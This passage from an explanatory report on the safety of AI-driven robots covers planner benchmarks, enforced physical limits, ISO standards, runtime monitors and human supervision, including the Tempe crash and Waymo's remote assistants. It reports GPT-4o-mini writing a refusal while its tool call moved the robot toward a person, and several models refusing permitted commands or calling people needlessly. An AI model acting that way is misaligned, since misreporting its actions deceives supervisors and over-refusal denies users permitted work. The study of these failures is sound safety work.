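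The researchers chose these five rules because ordinary software could easily enforce them. They argue that if a planner can't respect a fixed distance, nobody should trust it with a vaguer rule, such as not handing over a tool blade-first. Each model went through five sessions with the whole conversation in its prompt and five in which a summary replaced the older messages. The rules stayed in the prompt in all ten. The table shows the number of violations in 500 commands.

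| Model | Whole conversation | Summary of older messages |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19 | 36 |
| Qwen3 8B | 156 | 51 |

These are small or older models, and they received invented sensor readings and controlled no real robot. A first repetition in a physics simulation gave a similar ranking. Results varied a lot between identical sessions. With the whole conversation, GPT-4o-mini committed 6 violations in one session, 13 in another and none in the other three, so a developer who tested it only once would probably have seen no violations.

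In one case, a person stood 0.6 metres from the robot and the operator told it to move forward at half speed. GPT-4o-mini's written reply was a refusal, but its tool call moved the robot forward at half speed. A supervisor who relied on the written replies would have believed the robot was standing still.

The more careful models often refused commands that the rules allowed. In each session, the right response to 17 commands was to slow down to 30 percent. With the whole conversation in its prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash slowed down for fewer than two of these on average and refused the rest. A larger Qwen model broke no rules in simulation, but it flatly refused 62 percent of all commands. Bajrami and colleagues therefore recommend that separate software enforce fixed thresholds. The models would also be too slow to do this, since the three commercial ones typically took about four to six seconds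 per command.

### Newer models, real arms

In *LEASH*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested much stronger models, which directed a robot arm step by step. In most of their 92 simulated and 13 real tasks, the robot had to refuse a harmful request, find a safe way to carry out a legitimate one, react to a sudden hazard such as a cat jumping into the target basket, or remember an earlier warning. The researchers counted dangerous near misses, such as carrying a knife over someone's hand, as harm.

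Without added safety rules, the harm rate in simulation was 9 percent for Gemini 4 Argon, 11 percent for GPT-6 Astra, 18 percent for GPT-6.1 Sol and 61 percent for the smaller GPT-6 Luna. On the real arm, Claude Opus 5.5 caused harm in 3 of 13 runs. In one run it put a phone into a bowl of water, and in another it placed a pear on the plate of a user who had just mentioned a pear allergy.

Zhu and colleagues then gave the planner a written safety policy and added a separate model that read the same policy and could block the task, a single action, or a step such as opening the gripper. With both in place, GPT-6 Astra caused no harm in 276 simulated runs. The harm rate fell to 1.4 percent for GPT-6.1 Sol and 5.8 percent for Gemini 4 Argon. On the real arm, four of the five models tested caused no harm in 13 runs each. By the formula for clean records, a model with 13 harmless runs could still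 have a true harm rate of up to 21 percent.

The researchers introduced the policy and the checks together, so the experiment doesn't show how much the written rules achieved on their own. They probably did help, since before the policy the models performed poorly on tasks that needed a safer plan, such as carrying a drink around a laptop instead of over it. But in some simulated runs Gemini 4 Argon appeared to ignore the policy. The checks also depend on a learned model that interprets words and images, which makes them less certain than a limit on speed or position.

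These models were still too cautious. On the real arm, none of the four stronger ones managed to move a cleaver safely around a person's hand or pass someone a small knife, with or without the added safeguards. In many runs, the movement never began. The two OpenAI models among them had rarely declined such tasks in simulation, so a developer who tested only in simulation would have expected a more useful robot.

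A planner therefore needs more options than obeying or refusing. In *EmbodiSafety*, Cui, Zhao and colleagues (2026) distinguish six responses: proceed, refuse, ask a question, proceed with precautions, recover from a failure, or call a person. Their benchmark has 1,092 tasks based on single images and 540 based on sequences of images, all taken from generated video. An answer counts as correct only if the model picks the right response, identifies the risk and proposes a workable next step.

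Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest among the existing models, with 56.1 percent on single images and 61.5 percent on sequences. It never agreed to a harmful request, but it put needless restrictions on 49 percent of the harmless tasks based on single images. It also called a person in 22 percent of the cases where the robot could have recovered by itself. On the sequences that required precautions, even when GPT-6 Astra chose the right response and identified the risk, the precautions it proposed were inadequate 27 percent of the time. The scoring here was lenient, because a model had to list only half of the expected precautions.

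Cui and colleagues also trained a small model on 40,000 safety examples. Before the training, the model attempted recovery in about half of the cases that called for a person. Afterward it stopped doing so, but it also handed 56 percent of the recoverable cases to a person, up from 7 percent. In the canteen, that robot would call the supervisor so often that she might stop coming.

### From a test score to a kitchen

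Suppose a planner answers every benchmark question about stoves correctly. The catering firm would then know that the planner can apply the rule when asked about it, but not whether it will identify the nearest clear surface as a hob while planning many other steps, or where the VLA will put the trays. A closed-loop test, in which the robot acts and the simulator or a person judges the outcome, covers more of the chain from rule to action, though only for the robot and rooms tested.

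The number of decisions matters too. Gemini 2.5 Flash's record of no violations in 500 commands is good, but by the 3/n rule its violation rate could still be as high as 0.6 percent per command. At that rate, the canteen robot would commit about three violations a week if it received 100 commands each lunchtime. Even the 0.6 percent bound is too optimistic, because the five sessions used the same list of commands and so provide less evidence than five different lunches would.

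Benchmark designers fill their scenes with hazards that most tables don't have, such as a phone next to a bowl of water. An 11 percent harm rate in *LEASH* therefore doesn't mean that the robot would cause harm at one in nine ordinary tables. On the other hand, the designers can include only hazards that they think of or that their image generators produce. A low score on a simple test is still a good reason not to rely on a planner, but if a planner scores well, the result mainly justifies testing it on something harder.

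Google DeepMind doesn't ask customers to rely on its planner alone. It compares its safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, which each have holes but together stop most accidents, as long as the holes don't line up. If the planner and the VLA rely on the same greasy camera, both may miss the hob at once.

Google DeepMind's terms of use are stricter. They prohibit using Gemini Robotics ER 2 in healthcare, transport and any other area where safety protocols are vital and a malfunction could foreseeably cause death, injury or damage to property. A canteen kitchen with a lit stove arguably fits that description. The firm using the robot could switch the stove off while the robot works, or keep the robot in the dining room.

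The peanut rule is more difficult because a fence, which can keep an arm away from a hob, can't stop the robot from giving a guest the wrong sandwich. The robot has to recognise the food, remember the guest and connect the two, using the same learned models that put a pear on the wrong plate. Until the firm has much better evidence about its own robot, a person should check the guest's plate.

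## Which limits hold whatever the learned part decides?

An enforced limit, like one that keeps the canteen robot's arm off the hob, relies on quantities ordinary sensors can measure, such as force, speed, position and distance. Nobody has to predict what the learned policy will output, because the limit only has to stop some outputs from becoming movements.

### Caps and stops

A weak motor is the simplest enforced limit. If a joint can't push with more than 50 newtons, no output of the policy will make it push harder. Engineers can also bolt on a steel stop that the joint can't turn past, or have a separate controller cut the power when the arm moves too fast or leaves its permitted space. For a fixed arm, the forbidden space above the hob has the same coordinates every day. The canteen robot moves on wheels, so its controller has to work out where the hob is from an estimate of the robot's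 own position. If that estimate is off by 20 centimetres, the controller will place the forbidden space 20 centimetres away from where it should be.

A cap on force also implies a cap on speed. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) describes the usual rule, power and force limiting, under which a moving robot may touch a person as long as it transfers less than a set amount of energy. We can treat the part of the body it hits as a spring with stiffness *k*. Pressed until it pushes back with the largest acceptable force F_max, the spring stores an energy of F_max²/(2k). A collision at speed *v* supplies ½mv², where *m* is an effective mass calculated from the moving arm and the body part. Setting the two equal gives

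v_max = F_max / √(mk)

With an invented force limit of 150 newtons, a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre and an effective mass of 4 kilograms, the arm may move at up to 0.47 m/s. With a quarter of that mass, it could move twice as fast. The calculation assumes blunt contact, so the speed limit offers little protection if the arm is holding a fork.

An emergency stop works only if a person presses a button. In the most abrupt version, Stop Category 0, the button opens heavy switches that cut power to the motors at once. Other stops keep the power on while the robot brakes. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, treat the emergency stop as a supplement because, under safety standards, the main protection should work without anyone pressing a button. In their test cell, that protection is a light curtain, a row of beams that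 triggers a stop when someone walks through it. Whether the button or the light curtain triggered the stop, the robot may not start again until a person resets it.

The parts that carry out these stops are "safety-rated", meaning that engineers have calculated how often they will fail dangerously. Engineers start from the known failure rates of components, use two channels so that the stop still works if one fails, and add automatic checks that find nearly all faults. For the button and controller in a Siemens emergency-stop system, Ding and colleagues quote figures that add up to about six dangerous failures per billion hours. To show this by testing alone, an engineer would need some 500 million hours without a failure, by the 3/n rule. Nobody can do the same calculation for a learned policy, because it has no components with known failure rates.

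### What the industrial standard requires

The main standard for these measures is ISO 10218, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) revised in 2025. Part 1 (ISO, 2025) is for companies that make industrial robots. It sets requirements for emergency and protective stops, speed monitoring, limits on stopping time and distance, and mechanical or software limits on the robot's workspace. It also covers cybersecurity, because an intruder could change or remove a speed limit. Part 2 is for firms that install robots in a workplace. It has three times as many pages as the previous edition, according to IDEC's *Behind the ISO 10218 series safety standards updates in 2025* (2026).

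The new edition divides robots into two classes by their mass, force and speed. According to the consultancy IBF Solutions, Class I is for very weak robots, whose safety controls usually need to reach only performance level b on a scale from a to e. Most robots belong to Class II and must meet stricter requirements. The standard no longer uses the term "collaborative robot" because ISO holds that only an application can be collaborative. This makes sense, since the same arm may be harmless with a sponge and dangerous with a knife.

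Robots that work near people without a fence can use speed and separation monitoring. In *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026), a laser scanner measures the distance to the nearest person. The arm slows steadily as the person crosses an outer warning field and stops when they reach an inner protective field.

The inner field has to be large enough for the robot to stop before the person arrives. Suppose the person walks at speed v_h and the robot approaches at v_r, takes a time T to react, and then brakes at a rate *a*. Braking takes v_r/a seconds and covers v_r²/(2a) metres. With an allowance C for measurement errors, the required distance is

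S = v_h(T + v_r/a) + v_r T + v_r²/(2a) + C

The protective separation distance, S, is 1.9 metres when a person walks at 1.6 m/s towards a robot that moves at 1 m/s, reacts in 0.25 seconds and brakes at 2 m/s², with an allowance of 0.2 metres.

This distance changes as the robot ages and its load varies. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) calculates the effect of a reaction that takes 60 milliseconds longer, braking that weakens to 1.2 m/s² and uncertainty that grows by 10 centimetres. The required distance rises by almost a metre, to about 2.86 metres, and the weaker brakes account for 0.70 metres of the increase. A person 2 metres away, previously far enough, is now 0.86 metres too close. In the canteen, a greasy floor and a heavy stack of plates could increase the required distance, so the firm should measure the stopping distance under the worst conditions it expects.

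The firm may have to use these methods without being able to claim that its robot meets ISO 10218, because the standard is written for workplaces that exclude the public. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) also lists service robots that interact with the public, and applications with mobile platforms, among the exclusions from Part 1.

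### Handing over to a simpler controller

A robot that stops whenever it nears a limit is safe but does little work. Engineers can instead use a simplex architecture, which has a complex controller that does the job, a simple one whose behaviour they have verified, and a switch that selects which one controls the robot.

Before each movement the learned policy chooses, the switch checks whether the simple controller could still bring the robot to safety afterwards. If so, the movement goes ahead. Otherwise the simple controller takes over immediately. The robot starts in a state from which the simple controller can stop it safely, and every permitted movement leads to another such state, so the simple controller can always stop it safely.

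Suppose the canteen robot drives towards a table at 1 m/s, can brake at 2 m/s², and makes one decision every tenth of a second. It needs 0.25 metres to stop and travels 0.1 metres between decisions, so the switch lets the policy continue only while the table is at least 0.35 metres away. The engineers have to verify the brakes, the switch and the distance measurement, but not the policy.

*Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (Zhong, Liu and Wang, 2026) combines this idea with a VLA. The VLA and other planning software propose 8 or 16 possible movements, and a learned model ranks them by how much they would advance the task and how risky they look. A separate check, the shield, removes every movement that would break one of that robot's limits. The learned model can reorder the remaining movements, but it can't restore one the shield has removed. If none remain, the robot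 stops. It may then reverse to an earlier position, look for a new plan or, as a last resort, ask a person to steer it.

In 600 simulated runs, the full system's success rate was 7 percentage points higher than that of the shield without the learned ranking. It also missed fewer collisions when predicting them, 14 percent instead of 21. A predictor that misses one collision in seven is useful for choosing between permitted movements, but it shouldn't be allowed to overrule the shield. Zhong and colleagues also report how often the robot resorts to stopping, because otherwise a robot that never moved would look perfectly safe.

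The guarantee covers only hazards that the shield can represent. It excludes loads missing from the robot's model, sensor blind spots, and obstacles that bend or fold. A tablecloth hanging over the edge of a canteen table might therefore fall outside it.

### Deriving a safety filter

A safety filter intervenes more gently than a switch, because it changes a movement only as much as necessary. We can derive a simple filter for the distance between a robot and a person.

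Let *d* be the distance between them and d_min the smallest distance we want to allow. The safety margin is

h = d − d_min

The robot is within its limit as long as *h* is not negative. A filter that acted only when *h* reached zero would be too late, because a moving robot can't stop instantly. We therefore limit how fast the margin may shrink:

dh/dt ≥ −αh

The engineer chooses the positive number α. If α is 2 per second, a margin of 1 metre may shrink at up to 2 m/s, and a margin of 10 centimetres at up to 0.2 m/s. If the robot always uses the full allowance, the margin at time *t* is h(0)e^(−αt), which keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. Engineers call *h* a control barrier function.

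If the person stands still and the robot approaches at speed *v*, the distance shrinks at that speed, so dh/dt = −v. Putting this into the condition gives −v ≥ −α(d − d_min), or

v ≤ α(d − d_min)

With d_min = 0.5 metres and α = 2 per second, the robot may approach a person at up to 2 m/s from 1.5 metres away, but at no more than 0.5 m/s from 0.75 metres. At the shorter distance, the filter leaves a policy output of 0.4 m/s unchanged and reduces one of 1.2 m/s to 0.5 m/s. The laser-scanner cells follow a rule of the same form, with speed falling linearly as the person gets closer.

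Now let the person walk towards the robot at 1.6 m/s, a speed that engineers often assume for walking. Both of them now shorten the distance, so dh/dt = −(v + 1.6), and the condition becomes

v ≤ α(d − d_min) − 1.6

| Distance | Highest approach speed, person standing | Highest approach speed, person walking |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m | 2.0 m/s | 0.4 m/s |
| 1.3 m | 1.6 m/s | 0 |
| 1.0 m | 1.0 m/s | −0.6 m/s |
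| 0.75 m | 0.5 m/s | −1.1 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 0 | −1.6 m/s |

At 1.3 metres from a person, the robot must stand still. Any closer, the permitted speed is negative, so stopping is not enough and the robot must back away. It has no permitted movement if a wall is behind it, and backing away creates a new danger if another person is there.

A realistic aim for a filter is to have the robot standing still by the time a person reaches it, since no filter can keep a robot half a metre away from someone determined to walk up to it. The separation distance in the previous calculation achieves this aim. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) presents a filter built on the same basis, which predicts the smallest distance between the person and the robot while the robot reacts and brakes, and keeps that distance above a minimum.

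The brakes matter for the simple filter too. A robot that follows v = α(d − d_min) exactly must brake at αv, which is 4 m/s² at 2 m/s with α = 2. If the robot can manage only 2 m/s², the engineer has to halve either α or the top speed, or the robot will break a limit that the mathematics seemed to guarantee.

### What the guarantee assumes

The filter's guarantee holds whatever the policy proposes, but only if the measured distance is correct and the person behaves as the engineer assumed. If a child ran at 3 m/s instead of walking at 1.6 m/s, the robot would have to stop at 2 metres. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance* assumes that the person's acceleration stays constant during the short braking phase, and relies on the minimum distance to compensate for the error when it doesn't. This seems reasonable for someone walking past, but less so for someone who trips.

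Sensor errors directly affect whether and where the robot stops. If the sensor overstates every distance by 30 centimetres, the robot will stop 20 centimetres from a seated guest while its software records 50. If the sensor misses the guest, the filter receives no distance and lets the robot drive at full speed.

Many robots detect people with a camera and a learned detector, like the one in the canteen that misses a person in 1 percent of frames. A filter that takes its distances from such a detector doesn't depend on the policy, but it still depends on a learned component. The laser scanner avoids this because it measures the distance to anything in its way without having to recognise a person. However, a horizontally mounted scanner covers only one height, so it will detect the legs of someone walking past but may miss the arm of someone reaching across a table.

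### Alarms and false alarms

A robot can respect every limit on force and distance and still drop a tray of glasses. A runtime monitor is meant to detect that a task is going wrong early enough for the robot to stop or for someone to help. At each moment it calculates a score for how likely failure looks and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

Developers often set the threshold by conformal calibration. Suppose a developer records 99 successful runs, notes the peak score in each, and sets the threshold at the 90th lowest peak. If the next successful run happens under the same conditions, its peak is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks in the top ten, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 10 percent. The developer doesn't need to know how the monitor works or how its scores are distributed.

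This calculation limits false alarms, but it doesn't measure how many failures the monitor catches. A monitor that never raised an alarm would meet the 10 percent limit. Researchers therefore also report balanced accuracy. This is the average of the share of failures the monitor catches and the share of successes it doesn't flag, so random guessing scores 50 percent.

In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, Park, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a monitor on a VLA's internal numbers. The training labels showed only which runs had failed, but the monitor learned to find when the failures began. With OpenVLA in simulation, it reached a balanced accuracy of 85 percent on tasks it had trained on and 83 percent on new ones. With π0.5 on a harder benchmark, the figures were 86 and 71 percent. On a real arm, it scored between 91 and 97 percent. The monitor took about a millisecond per step, while a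 vision-language model given the same runs took 2.3 seconds and was less accurate.

A monitor that reacts to the current image may notice a mistake only after the robot has made it. Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *ReAP*, added a second model that predicts the result of the proposed movement. On a real robot, the combined monitor had a balanced accuracy of 90 percent for stacking plates, 80 percent for picking up cubes and 71 percent for folding cloth. The researchers recorded the alarms without letting them interrupt the robot, so these figures don't show how many failures an alarm would have prevented.

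Both of these monitors need examples of failure, which may be expensive if the robot handles glass. In *Progress Probes P²*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) built a monitor using only successful runs. It estimates from the policy's internal numbers how much of the task remains, and raises an alarm if the robot falls too far behind the usual schedule. If we pick one failed and one successful run at random, it gives the failed one the higher alarm score about 78 percent of the time, both in simulation and on a real robot. But it might not detect a robot that puts the trays on the stove smoothly and on time.

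As with the canteen robot's person detector, most alarms are false if what they warn of is rare. Suppose a robot succeeds in 96 percent of runs, and its monitor catches 80 percent of failures but also raises false alarms in 10 percent of successful runs. In 1,000 runs, the monitor catches 32 of the 40 failures and raises 96 false alarms, so three in four alarms are false. Park and colleagues averaged their results over settings that allow false alarms in 15, 20 or 25 percent of successful runs, which would give one canteen supervisor a lot of false alarms to handle.

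The limit on false alarms also holds only if the new run is the same kind of run as the 99 used for calibration, which it may not be if there are new cups, a moved camera or an updated policy. Accuracy can fall too. One older monitor that Park and colleagues tested on a real arm was 99 percent accurate on familiar tasks with cubes and 80 percent accurate on unfamiliar ones. Monitors are therefore least dependable when conditions change, which is also when the policy is most likely to fail. The firm should recalibrate after every update, but it can't recalibrate in advance for changes it doesn't know about.

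### Robots that ask for help

Developers can use the same kind of calibration to decide when a planner should ask a person. Ren, Dixit and colleagues introduced this method in *Robots That Ask for Help* (2023). The planner, a language model, lists several possible next steps and gives each a probability. The robot keeps every step whose probability is above a threshold. If only one step is left, the robot carries it out, and if several are left, it asks the person to choose.

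In the canteen, the supervisor might say "put the cup away" when a china cup and a paper cup are both on the table. The planner assigns a probability of 55 percent to putting the china cup in the rack, 35 percent to putting the paper cup in the bin, and 10 percent to everything else. Two steps are above the 20 percent threshold, so the robot asks which cup she means.

The developers choose the threshold using example situations in which people have marked the right step. They can set it so that the robot keeps the right step among its options in, say, 90 percent of new situations. If they want 99 percent, they have to lower the threshold, and the robot asks more questions. The percentage is again an average over situations like the examples, so it may be wrong in a room with different objects or with a supervisor who phrases her instructions differently.

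Calibration also doesn't make asking for help an enforced limit. If the planner is confident in a wrong step, it keeps only that step as an option and carries it out without asking. This should be rare if the calibration still holds, but it is also when a person's help would be most useful.

### Hazards that depend on meaning

Suppose the canteen holds a family day and the robot hands a cup of hot tea to a four-year-old. The arm moves slowly, its grip is gentle and the cup stays upright, so no limit on force, speed or position would prevent this. The distance filter might, but only by stopping the robot from handing anything to anyone.

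To block this handover and allow the others, a filter has to detect that the cup is hot and that the person is a child. A temperature sensor in the gripper can measure the heat, but recognising a child takes a camera and a learned classifier. The limit would then hold whatever the planner decided, unless the classifier misclassified the child as an adult.

Developers therefore leave such hazards largely to the learned part. Google's *Gemini Robotics On-Device Model Card* (2025) recommends an embodied reasoning model for "semantic safety", meaning dangers that depend on what things are and what they are for. If that model misjudges the tea, the low-level controllers will avoid collisions but still deliver the cup.

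The firm can sometimes replace a limit that depends on meaning with a cruder one that doesn't. For example, it could forbid the robot from handing anyone a cup above 50 degrees. The firm could enforce this rule with a single sensor, but the robot could no longer serve hot tea to adults. This approach works for heat, which is easy to measure, but less well for peanuts, which are harder to detect.

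### Robots that fall when the power goes off

All the stops described so far depend on a robot being harmless without power. That is roughly true of an arm bolted to the floor and of the wheeled canteen robot. A walking robot has to keep adjusting its balance, so it falls over if someone cuts the power. Ding and colleagues call this the fail-passive gap, because ordinary safety engineering relies on machines becoming safe once they are switched off.

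In one study, a Unitree G1, a small humanoid robot, carried cubes between two workstations in an area of 3 by 1.5 metres. When someone crossed the light curtain or pressed the emergency stop, a safety-rated controller sent a wireless signal to the robot. Software on the robot then commanded the balancing software to bring it to a standstill. The robot also had to stand still if the connection failed.

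The engineers can use established methods to assess everything up to the controller's signal. They have no failure rate for the last stage, when the robot has to finish its stride and stay upright. That stage depends on a computer that isn't safety-rated and on the balancing software, which in many humanoids is itself a learned policy. The enforced limit therefore depends on the part it is supposed to restrain, so Ding and colleagues don't claim that the whole system meets a certified safety level.

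Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans* reports that some humanoids now weigh nearly 200 pounds (about 90 kilograms), though their makers know of no one who has been seriously hurt by one. Makers have tried several ways to reduce the danger from falls. The German company Neura Robotics designed its two-legged robot to collapse onto itself if it can't recover its balance, so that it doesn't topple onto someone. Dexmate puts its robots on wheels, with the battery and electronics in the base.

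Agility Robotics, an American maker of warehouse humanoids, announced Digit 5 in September 2026. According to techAU's *Agility Robotics lifts the cage*, the 129-kilogram robot has a separate safety controller that can make it sit down when a person comes close. Sitting makes sense because a seated robot has less far to fall. But Digit 5 uses AI as well as sensors to watch for people, so the response may still depend on learned perception. Customers won't get early access until 2027.

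China's first national standards for humanoids take effect on 1 April 2027. They recommend that humanoids walk no faster than 0.5 m/s near people, as Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026) reports. This limit reduces the force of a collision but has little effect on how hard a robot falls. When a rigid 1.8-metre pole topples, its top hits the floor at about 7 m/s. A robot that bends its knees on the way down would land more slowly, but still faster than walking pace.

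ISO 25785-1 will be the international standard for industrial robots that need active control to keep their balance, whether they have two legs, four legs or wheels. The British standards body BSI says in the proposal that existing standards don't suffice because the one for driverless trucks excludes self-balancing robots, ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of moving around, and the one for service robots doesn't apply to industry.

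Work on the new standard began in May 2025, and more than 120 experts from 17 countries are taking part, according to ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화*. ISO has produced a committee draft, which national members still have to review and vote on. The organisers hope to publish the final version around May 2028. The standard will cover only the robots themselves. A second part will cover installing them in a workplace, and neither part will apply to homes or public places.

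Until then, the most dependable limit on a walking robot may be an enclosure, like the Plexiglas one that Agility uses for its older robots at a car-parts factory.

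## Can a person watching the robot step in when it matters?

The canteen robot can't work inside a Plexiglas enclosure, because guests sit at the tables it clears. The catering firm therefore relies partly on its supervisor, who watches the robot and can press a stop button. How much protection she provides depends mostly on how fast the danger develops and how closely she is still watching after months without an accident.

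### From noticing to stopping

Suppose the robot swings a stack of trays towards the hob. The supervisor might need 0.6 seconds to notice the movement, 0.5 to understand where it will end, 0.2 to decide to interfere and 0.2 to press the stop button. Her response then takes 1.5 seconds, even if the signal reaches the robot instantly. An arm moving at 1 m/s travels 1.5 metres in that time, and if it brakes at 2 m/s², it needs another 25 centimetres to stop. Many arms can't reach that far, so the trays would already be on the hob. The calculation assumes that she is looking at the robot with her hand near the button.

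Slowing the arm to 0.1 m/s would give her a better chance, because it would travel only 15 centimetres while she responded, but the robot would take ten times as long over every tray. The firm could instead have the planner show each step on a screen five seconds before the arm moves. She could then reject "put the trays on the hob" in time. But if the planner has mistaken the hob for a counter, the screen will show "put the trays on the counter", and she will probably let it go ahead. Wiener worried that people would understand a machine too late, and the same problem arises here over seconds instead of months.

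### Watching a machine that rarely fails

People watch less carefully when an automated system is also monitoring. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students monitor gauges in a simple flight simulation. Some had an automated aid that was reliable but not perfect. When the aid failed to report an event, these students missed it 41 percent of the time, while students without the aid missed only 3 percent of the same events.

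The students weren't pilots and risked nothing, but people also defer to machines in what looks like an emergency. For *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, Robinette and colleagues (2016) had a robot lead 26 volunteers to a meeting room, then filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off an alarm. All 26 followed the robot, although it had just guided half of them badly.

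The problem may get worse as robots improve. If the canteen robot does something dangerous once in 300 lunches, a supervisor who works 250 days a year will work for more than a year, on average, before she sees it happen. On all the other days, looking away does no harm. A runtime monitor could alert her, but if three in four of its alarms are false, she may start to ignore them.

Drivers of partly automated cars face the same task. *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems* (Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues, 2024) analysed interviews with 99 users of Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" Beta, which steers and brakes while the driver supervises. In 7 of the 26 passages in which users described its braking as safe, the car hadn't braked as they wanted. Two of these users felt safe because they could quickly take over, and one kept a foot on the accelerator almost all the time to do so.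 Another user didn't want to be bothered with lane changes and trusted the car to do them properly. The researchers recruited users through social media, and the users' accounts of how they felt don't show how fast they would react.

*Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) reports that drivers in earlier studies took about 3 seconds on average to respond when an automated car prompted them to take over. Eriksson and Stanton then had 26 people drive in a simulator at 70 miles per hour (113 km/h) and let them take back control without time pressure. The median time was 4.6 seconds for drivers who had only been watching the road and 6.1 seconds for those who had been doing something else. The slowest took nearly 26 seconds. Drivers can probably respond faster in an emergency, but in these experiments the car alerted them when it was time to act. A supervisor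 who has to notice the problem herself may need longer.

### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, and one employee sat behind the wheel to supervise it. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published its findings in 2019.

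The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, then an unknown object, then a bicycle, and switched between these several times. Each time it did, it discarded her earlier positions, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. Its designers had not provided for pedestrians who cross the road outside a pedestrian crossing. The software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, then waited one second before acting, a delay Uber's engineers had added to prevent hard braking in response to false alarms. The warning sounded 0.2 seconds before the car hit her.

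The supervisor couldn't have acted on that warning, but the car was more than 100 metres away when its sensors first detected Herzberg. It was travelling at about 43 miles per hour (69 km/h). At that speed, a driver who responded in 1.5 seconds and braked at 7 m/s² would have stopped within about 55 metres. It was dark, so a person might have seen Herzberg later than the sensors did, but the NTSB concluded that an attentive supervisor would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe. The supervisor had spent about a third of the trip looking away from the road, and her phone was streaming a television show. She looked up about one second before the impact.

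The NTSB named the supervisor's distraction as the probable cause of the crash. It also criticised Uber for supervising its test drivers poorly and for doing too little about complacency, the tendency to stop checking a machine that usually works. A few months earlier, Uber had cut the number of employees in each car from two to one. It had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber therefore relied mainly on the supervisor to prevent a crash, even though its own decisions had made her more likely to fail.

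### One helper, ten robots

A firm with many robots may not want to pay for one watcher per machine. It can have the robots ask for help when they get stuck, as Ultra's packing robots do, and have one remote operator look after several of them. The firm then has to know how long a robot will wait for help.

Suppose one operator serves ten robots, and each needs two minutes of help every half hour. Together they make one request every three minutes, so the operator is busy for two minutes in every three. The simplest queueing model assumes that requests arrive at random at a constant average rate, that the time needed for each varies randomly around its average (with an exponential distribution), and that the operator deals with them in order and takes no breaks. If *s* is the average length of a request and ρ the share of time the operator is busy, the average wait before help begins is

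W = s × ρ / (1 − ρ)

With *s* = 2 minutes and ρ = 2/3, W is 4 minutes. An operator who is free a third of the time can still keep robots waiting, because several may need help at once. Adding robots makes the wait grow much faster than the workload.

| Robots per operator | Share of time busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33% | 1 minute |
| 10 | 67% | 4 minutes |
| 12 | 80% | 8 minutes |
| 14 | 93% | 28 minutes |
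| 15 | 100% | grows without limit |

These figures somewhat overstate the wait for a small group, since a robot that is already waiting doesn't make another request. If each of the ten robots asks for help once per half hour of working time, the wait falls to about two minutes when this is taken into account. In the simple model, having two operators jointly serve twenty robots also shortens the average wait, to 1.6 minutes.

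The assumption of a constant rate is more dangerous, because it fails when many robots meet the same problem. On 20 December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights across the city. Waymo, the Alphabet company that runs the largest American robotaxi service, said afterwards that its cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes asked a person to confirm. These requests spiked, and some cars waited so long for an answer that they added to the traffic jams.

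### What the robotaxi firms disclosed

Among robots that learn, robotaxis have the longest public record. Waymo (2026) reports that its 3,000 vehicles drive more than four million miles and provide over 400,000 rides a week. About 70 remote assistants are on duty at any time, or about one for every 43 cars.

Waymo's remote assistants advise its robotaxis but don't steer or drive them, and only a team in the United States may move a stopped car, according to a Reuters report in The Star, *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). The assistants don't watch the road and wait to brake. They mostly answer multiple-choice questions from the car, according to a Waymo spokesperson quoted in Blaze Media's *Waymo denies overseas 'response agents' secretly operate its driverless taxis* (2026). The car can reject their suggestions, according to Interaksyon's *Waymo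 defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

Waymo's figures support its claim that people don't secretly drive the cars. Seventy assistants provide 11,760 hours of work a week, which would come to less than two minutes per ride even if they were busy every second. But the figures don't show how often the assistants help. According to The Verge, Waymo wrote in a letter to US senator Edward Markey that the interactions typically last only seconds. At ten seconds each, the assistants would have time for about ten per ride, though the real number may be far lower.

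In February 2026, Senator Edward J. Markey sent seven autonomous vehicle companies 14 questions about their use of remote helpers. His office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) describes the companies' answers. None of them disclosed how often its helpers step in, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Only Tesla allowed its remote helpers to drive its robotaxis directly, SOFX's *AV Companies Hid Their Human Backstop From the Public, Senate Report Finds* (2026) reports.

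Senator Edward J. Markey's letter to the companies cited an anonymous former Waymo operator who said in 2021 that they had intervened about 30 times a day. For 2020, Waymo reported 21 disengagements, or cases in which the automated system stops driving, in more than 600,000 miles. The two figures may measure different things, but outsiders can't tell without common definitions.

About half of Waymo's assistants work in the Philippines, and Markey objected that the distance could cause delays. Waymo put the delay at roughly 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad. A car at 50 km/h travels about 3.5 metres in 250 milliseconds. That is serious if a person has to brake the car remotely, but it hardly matters when they are telling a stationary car whether a lane is closed.

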